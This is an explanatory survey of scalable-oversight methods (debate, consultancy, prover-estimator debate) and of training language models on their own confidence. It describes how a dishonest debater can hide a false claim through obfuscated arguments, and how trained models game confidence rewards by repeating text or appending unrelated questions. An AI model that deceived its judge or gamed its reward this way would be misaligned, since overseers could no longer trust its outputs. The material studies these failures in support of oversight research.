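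A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose two model instances, Alice and Bob, debate how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice splits it again. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

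Irving and colleagues compare debate with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks one agent's answer can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. The comparison assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

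"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Its accuracy was 88.9% when the debaters chose six pixels, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were random.

### Debates with hidden and visible evidence

Later experiments gave language models a similar advantage over the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two instances of GPT-4-Turbo argued over three rounds for different answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. A tool checked whether their quotations came from the story. The researchers also tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

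| Help given to the judge | Model as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where the consultant had no opponent to contradict it. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped a model more when it defended the right answer. To limit biases that also affect pairwise comparisons, the researchers capped argument length and had model judges read each debate in both orders.

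The debaters' advantage in these tests was access to the story, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as maths, logic and science, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

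Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is a weak comparison when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also let the judge answer without any help. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat this baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article worked even better. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Three rounds of debate worked no better than one round.

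Debate had a clearer benefit when the models could choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant usually chose the right answer, and judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer in a debate, judges were somewhat less accurate if the first model had chosen correctly, but much better at noticing if it hadn't. This is useful if the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, because a judge that always believes the model would reinforce its mistakes.

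### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second instance of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither setup requires a model to argue for an assigned answer.

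The researchers tested the judge on problems with known results: 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the model has to infer a rule from example grids. They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which averages one score for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of solutions of that type that the judge finds and the share of its verdicts of that type that are correct.

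Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60 of 100 solutions are right, that judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%, because it identifies no wrong solutions. If it rejected 20 of the 40 wrong solutions and still approved all the right ones, its macro-F1 would rise to 76%.

The table shows how adding a critic changes macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

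| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 or +7.3 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

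The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two changes are not. The larger Qwen pairing has two figures because the gain depended on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt improved the consultancy result and reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points, the estimate Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable. They didn't repeat the puzzle tests with the simpler prompt, so those gains may also depend on the prompt's wording.

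In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. Adding a second consultant on the programming problems still gave worse results than debate, so extra computation alone doesn't account for the improvement.

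Rebuttals had no measurable effect. With only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the judge reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases for these pairings, so a single critique is enough for a one-off check.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying solutions than the judge is alone, a difference called the *critic–judge gap*, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the gap was close to zero, and the judges did less of their own checking after reading a critic's statement. The strong model had a generation–verification gap in every pairing, including these two, so that gap wasn't enough for the critic to help.

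These conditions fit the results, but there were only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability could explain the difference. A team can still measure both conditions on labelled examples before it adds a critic.

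When debate worked, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. Someone who only wants the most accurate verdict could therefore have the strong model classify the solution without a judge. The judge is needed when there is reason to distrust the strong model's verdict, but these tests didn't include a critic that was trying to deceive.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

Judging a debate is harder when both sides must defend their positions to the end. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the debaters change sides. Two strong models that disagree look for the claim that causes their disagreement and discuss the evidence, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge then reads the discussion.

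The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They selected 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one model in the pair was right. Two weak judges averaged 49.2% accuracy with debate, 57.0% when they read two independent explanations, and 62.1% with collaborative discussion.

Always accepting the answer from the stronger model in each pair, Claude or Kimi, would have given 64.6% accuracy. Discussion beat this rule for GLM and Kimi, 67.6% to 64.9%, but did much worse for GPT-4o and Claude, 56.5% to 64.4%. The judges also added little, because the models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer almost every time. If the stronger model gives up a right answer during the discussion, the judge is unlikely to reject the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

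### Obfuscated arguments

Judged debate has a deeper problem when one debater breaks a question into parts. The other might know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments.

In an example debate, Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows from a fast test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method for ordinary computers can find them in a reasonable time. To refute her, he has to choose a range that contains a factor. If he chooses wrongly, Alice can defend every later claim truthfully, and the judge sees no mistake.

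Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. She only has to break an easy question into parts that neither debater can answer. Refuting a lie is then harder than telling it, whereas Irving and colleagues hoped it would be easier.

One remedy is to avoid splitting up the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large program, they would have to explain why every part of the code works, whereas in ordinary debate they can focus on one disputed line.

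### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each one is true. Alice, rather than Bob, then has to find a mistake, by picking one subclaim and saying whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

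In the last round, her reward is

reward = direction × (human verdict − Bob's probability)

where the direction is +1 if she says Bob's probability is too low and −1 if she says it is too high, and the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Earlier rounds use the same formula, but their rewards are smaller and they replace the human verdict with one implied by Bob's probabilities for the next set of subclaims.

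Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the four is false and gives each a 0.75 probability of being true. If a person can judge the subclaims directly and Alice says that one of Bob's probabilities is too low, her expected reward is

0.75 × (1 − 0.75) + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75) = 0

She also gains nothing on average by saying it is too high. Bob's probabilities already imply that one of the steps in her argument fails, so he has rejected the argument without finding the false step.

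The same tactic could defeat a true argument, since Bob can also give low probabilities to subclaims that are true. An honest Alice is certain to come out ahead only under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly herself, which the researchers call *provability*. Her argument must also have *stability*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if

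chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a proof where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. Ten steps that each have a 1% chance of being wrong can give a 10% chance that the proof fails. Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence therefore suit the method better than long chains of deduction.

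If an argument is split up over d levels, the main theorem gives two bounds on Alice's expected payoff:

honest Alice with a stable, provable argument: payoff ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

any Alice, against a suitable Bob: payoff ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. The upper bound doesn't require stability or provability, so a dishonest Alice can't avoid it by making her argument obscure. If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may also lose. The researchers accept this because Bob can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when their subclaims are this delicate.

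The computation Bob needs is comparable to Alice's only in a limited sense. It grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 16,000 for four and over 10 billion for ten. Bob's computation also grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest payoff is at least 1/256, or about 0.004, so η has to be smaller than that for the bounds to be useful. An η of 0.001 multiplies Bob's computation by a million.

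The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem, caused by how that preprint defined stability. The theorem concerns debaters trained until neither can do much better, and the bound on a dishonest Alice assumes that Bob can adapt to her strategy. Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues mostly tested models that were only prompted to debate, so their experiments don't show whether training would produce debaters that behave as the theorem requires, or whether real arguments are stable enough for an honest debater to win.

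## Training a model on its own confidence

A developer can use a model's internal signal, such as its confidence, as the reward in reinforcement learning. This changes the model itself, which a vote, a probe or a debate need not do. The training requires no answer keys, which are scarce for hard problems. But without them, it also lacks the outside information that would reveal when the model is confident and wrong.

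### How one training step works

Most of these methods use *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, often 7 to 16.
2. The training program gives each response a reward.
3. It turns the rewards into advantages relative to the group's average.
4. It changes the weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

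advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Two limits keep the changes to the model small. *Clipping* gives no further credit once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. A penalty, weighted by β, grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

Normally, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one of four responses is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

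Suppose the reward is self-certainty and the four responses score 22, 20, 19 and 19. Their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. If the only right answer is one of the last two, the update makes it less likely. Only differences within the group affect the advantages, so a signal that separates easy questions from hard ones but does not distinguish between responses to the same question is useless here.

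### Three rewards without an answer key

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduce Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It uses self-certainty as the only reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, which rewards low average token entropy. *TTRL* (2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning, which gives a reward of 1 to each response whose final answer matches the group's most frequent answer and 0 to the rest. TTRL needs answers that a program can extract and compare, while Intuitor and RENT can score any text.

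For Intuitor, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on two maths benchmarks and two code benchmarks.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

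On maths, Intuitor did almost as well as training with known answers, and on code, which it had not been trained on, it did better. It also learned quickly, reaching 81.1% on GSM8K after ten steps, compared with 75.8% for training with known answers.

The RENT experiments trained models on the questions they were later tested on, except for GSM8K, which has a separate training set. The models never saw the answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a control in which the model was rewarded only for formatting the answer correctly.

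| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 34.2 |
| Correct format only | 91.1 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 13.9 | 35.7 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 90.0 | 82.3 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 36.8 |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 92.9 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 36.1 |

RENT's largest lead over TTRL, on AIME 2024, is about three of 30 problems. A chart in the same paper shows RENT at 79.1% on MATH500, not 82.3%, so the MATH500 gain is uncertain too.

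### Why training sharpens existing preferences

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically what the majority reward does. Suppose each round of training finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the current model. The solution is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Responses with the majority answer earn 1 and all others earn 0. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then

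new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7. The table shows an answer that starts at 0.40 and a competing answer that starts at 0.35.

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Rival answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The formula does not include correctness, so training removes errors when the majority answer is right but almost eliminates the right answer when it is the rival. Traces that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so training also preserves poor reasoning that leads to that answer.

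In practice, each training step goes only part of the way to the full update. He et al. prove that p still approaches 1, but their theorem as stated assumes only that the majority answer never changes and that p rises at every step, which isn't enough to guarantee the result. For example, the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on keeps rising but never passes 0.60.

The proof in their appendix adds the missing assumption that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. If p levelled off at 0.60, a full update from there would still raise it to 0.80. Each step would have to add at least that fraction of the remaining 0.20, so p could not level off. One inequality in the published proof is reversed, but a bound based on the starting value of p gives the same limit.

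The derivation also uses the current model as the penalty's reference in each round. If the reference were always the original model, p would stop at 0.64 with β = 1. The choice of reference matters little at the penalty strengths developers use. Intuitor's β was 0.005, at which a full update with a 0-or-1 reward would multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰. The experiments by He and colleagues used no penalty by default.

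Training on single problems behaved as the theory predicts. On four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per step, the majority answer stayed the same throughout training, and its share of the samples rose from 7%–15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

He and colleagues give only a proof sketch for entropy and probability rewards and say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that rewarding self-certainty reduces entropy, but only for a simplified model in which every probability can change independently.

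In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 runs, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. It changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy over a whole set of questions, because it moves a single response towards the majority answer, which is often more accurate than a single response. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can outperform the original model's majority vote. This can happen because a model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can change the majority answer to another.

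### How much of the early gain is formatting

A program that marks maths answers usually looks for them in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so a model can score higher just by learning to use that format. To separate this effect from any improvement at maths, Zhang and colleagues counted Qwen2.5-3B's right answers on MATH500 with and without the required format while training it on its own confidence.

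| Training steps | Right, correct format | Right, any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The marked score rose by 28 in the first 20 steps, but the model solved two fewer problems. Formatting accounts for the whole gain. By step 40, the model had lost 30 right answers. (The paper's text gives a loss of 56, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 right answers, not 235.)

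Zhang and colleagues attribute both the early improvement and the later decline to falling entropy. As entropy falls, the model uses fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which at first helps it finish within the length limit but later makes it stick with its first approach. Base models with high entropy gained the most, and instruction-tuned models gained little.

Formatting doesn't always explain all of RENT's gains. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the format reward accounted for all of the gain on GSM8K but only about a fifth of it on MATH500 and AIME. For Mistral-7B, however, RENT beat the format reward by less than two points on every benchmark. On GSM8K, RENT raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.5% to 57.7%, while rewarding the format alone raised it to 56.5%.

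### Rise and collapse

He et al. tested what happens when training continues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with five rewards: the majority answer, self-certainty, low token entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole response. In the early phase, training on the majority answer matched or beat training on known answers on three sets of competition problems. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

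Changing the temperature, the update size, the penalty or the number of samples almost always affected only how soon the decline began. With the most stable setting, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Taking more samples per question makes the majority answer more reliable, but it also pushes the model more strongly towards that answer, and the collapse came sooner. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, training stayed stable for the whole first pass.

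A second test, on a different model, ran longer than the original Intuitor experiments, which made one pass through the data. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with three of these rewards for 300 steps, or about six passes. Accuracy rose sharply in the first pass with all three. Later it fell, first with token entropy, then with average log-probability and last with self-certainty, the reward Intuitor uses. Intuitor's final accuracy on GSM8K was 1.1%, down from 68.6% before training.

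The models that failed did so in ways that matched their rewards:

| Reward | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product |
| Low token entropy or high average log-probability | Repeated text, which is easy to predict |
| Self-certainty | Unrelated extra questions after the answer |

The last of these failures contradicts a claim made for Intuitor. Zhao, Kang and colleagues found that when a frozen copy of the original model calculated self-certainty, the trained model learned around step 100 to append a problem it had already solved. This didn't happen when the model being trained scored itself. They concluded that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation, but over 300 steps the updated scorer failed in much the same way.

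A developer who has no labelled questions may not notice the decline. In a later test of Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B, reported in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80 while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Longer responses are one warning sign that a developer can detect without labels. In the runs by Ghimire and colleagues, responses began to lengthen when accuracy began to fall.

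He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their own results include an exception. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout training. Zhang and colleagues also found that a Qwen model specialised in maths kept improving. Sharpening may have done less harm to these two models because their confidence was a better guide to correctness at the start.

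He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a test of a model's potential. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with known answers, which used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. Measuring that requires an answer key, although they say the test needs no labels.

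### Ways to keep the gains

The simplest way to prevent collapse is to train on few problems. In 600-step runs with the majority reward, training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. By the end of training, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512.

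This suits TTRL, which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. On 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up. But if the model's majority answer to a question is wrong, training makes the error nearly unanimous, and anyone who later samples the model to check that answer will see strong agreement on the wrong answer.

Several variants try to avoid rewarding weak majorities. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the reliability of the vote as varying by prompt, since each vote comes from a limited number of samples. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when the consensus is strong, and otherwise rules out unlikely answers. Neither approach helps with errors that the model repeats in almost every sample.

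PRISM combines self-certainty with scores from GenPRM, the step scorer that writes and runs short programs. It calculates an advantage from each score separately and adds them:

advantage = γ × self-certainty advantage + step-score advantage

where γ sets the weight of self-certainty. The table shows percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B after six passes through the data.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva |
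|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| Step scores | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| Both (PRISM) | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 |
| Known answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 |

When trained on step scores alone, the model gradually stopped putting its answers in boxes, so the marking program counted them as wrong. Rewarding self-certainty helped the model keep the format, while the step scores kept it from becoming confident whether or not its answers were correct.

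Ghimire and colleagues report that PRISM beat Intuitor by an average of 34 points. The advantage was 54 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, which had collapsed under Intuitor, and 14 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, which mostly had not. Stopping Intuitor's training early would have narrowed the gap. PRISM also relies on labels indirectly, because GenPRM's developers used known answers to train GenPRM.

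Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), from Lu and colleagues, uses only self-certainty, but a response must compare well across most of its range of token values to earn a reward. SIF sorts the self-certainty values of a response's tokens from highest to lowest and averages them within each of ten windows spread across that ranking. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. SIF leaves out short responses and skips a question when all the remaining responses earn the same reward.

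Suppose one response leads another by a wide margin in three windows and trails slightly in seven. It could have the higher overall average, so Intuitor would favour it, but under SIF neither response beats the other.

The researchers trained three small models and tested them on 12 maths and science benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy. SIF's figures come from the end of training, while the self-certainty and majority-answer figures come from the checkpoint that did best on validation questions.

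| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority answer | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Known answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF lasted longer than Intuitor and needed no labels to choose a stopping point, but it selected correct responses only slightly better than chance. Near the end of training, 73.3% of the responses it kept were correct, compared with 71.1% of all responses.

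*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses another confidence reward, which favours responses that would require only a small change to the weights. The method beat Intuitor by 3.3 points on maths with Qwen2.5-7B, but it did less well in Lu and colleagues' comparison, where applying it to Llama reduced average accuracy from 24.7% to 21.6%.

SIF also beat training with known answers on both Qwen models. A reward calculated from confidence can't contain more information about correctness than the answer key, so the gain must come partly from something else, such as longer responses or abilities that many kinds of training would bring out.

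### Gains from random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a test of that possibility in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. RENT raised the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark by 17.5 points. The set-ups differ, but a gain of this size from a Qwen model is weak evidence that the reward carried useful information.

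Llama and OLMo2 models, however, gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations.

The first is clipping, which affects tokens differently depending on their probability, even though random advantages average out to zero. With a 20% limit, a token at probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before clipping stops the update from raising it further, while one at 0.90 can rise to 1. This could reinforce the model's existing habits, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in code, which helps it with maths. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy.

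Another explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

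The third explanation is that strong models improve under many kinds of training. Its supporters argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the input matters even when the reward is random. When an OLMo-2 model was trained on random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with a maths instruction.

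He and colleagues found something similar with the majority reward. They trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all its majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, yet accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still rose. The model can't have learned the right answers from the labels, so the practice itself must have helped.

The effect of random rewards doesn't explain all the gains from confidence rewards. In tests by Zhao, Kang and colleagues, random rewards caused a collapse while Intuitor gave stable improvements, and Intuitor also worked on Llama and OLMo models. A convincing test of a confidence reward would include random and format-only controls, several model families, and problems published after the models were trained.

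### Rewards from checking the answer

A reward can also come from having the model check its finished answer, instead of measuring its confidence as it writes. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen3 models wrote solutions and then judged them in response to a second prompt, and this judgment was used as the reward.

This worked much better than rewarding low entropy. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but they then partly recovered. The model's true accuracy rose throughout. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

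He and colleagues describe this as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. But the reward still comes from the model's own judgement, so it is an internal signal by the definition used here. Countdown answers are unusually easy to check, so the result may not hold for questions of fact.

When a program checks the answers, the check no longer depends on the model's judgement. He and colleagues cite LADDER, which tests proposed integrals numerically; Absolute Zero, which runs code; and AlphaProof, which uses the proof checker Lean to verify each proof. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds tool verification to TTRL, so that a popular wrong answer can lose its majority instead of gaining votes in every round.

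Learned checkers can judge work that no program can grade, but a model trained with them may learn to produce bad work that they accept. *Checking the Checkers* notes that whether this happens depends on the model as well as the checker, because a model can't learn to exploit an error if it never produces the text that triggers it.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues used a learned checker to train DeepSeekMath-V2, released in 2025. The model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which the proof assistant Lean can't check and which have no final answer to compare with a known one.

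The researchers first trained a grader on proofs that human experts had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamental flaw. The grader lists the problems it finds and then gives a score. Its reward depends on how close that score is to the expert's:

score reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

A grader could still earn its reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second check, called meta-verification, to judge whether the problems listed are real and justify the score, and they multiplied the grader's reward by the result. The average quality of the grader's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores, though the quality ratings came from the second check itself.

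The grader then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs. This model also has to assess its own proof in the same format:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high if the model's own score matches the grader's and its comments pass the second check. A model that writes a worthless proof can get 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but gets 0 if it rates the proof as complete. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore scores highest by finding and fixing errors before it submits the proof.

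The reward for honesty doesn't produce calibrated confidence. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Claiming a score of 1 gives an expected match of 0.6, while claiming 0.5 gives 0.5, so the reward favours claiming that the proof is complete. The Brier penalty used to train stated confidence would instead favour reporting 0.6.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, using heavy computation at test time that included many proofs and checks per problem. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Human experts marked the proofs, so these results don't depend on the grader's scores.

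He et al. list DeepSeekMath-V2 with AlphaProof among methods with external rewards, but its grader is a language model rather than an external check. The reward isn't intrinsic either, because the grader learned from human scores. DeepSeek's researchers labeled new proofs by running the grader many times and using the second check to confirm the problems it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely. An error that both checks consistently miss would earn full marks and could become more common with training. Lean would reject the same error in a formal proof, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean correctly.
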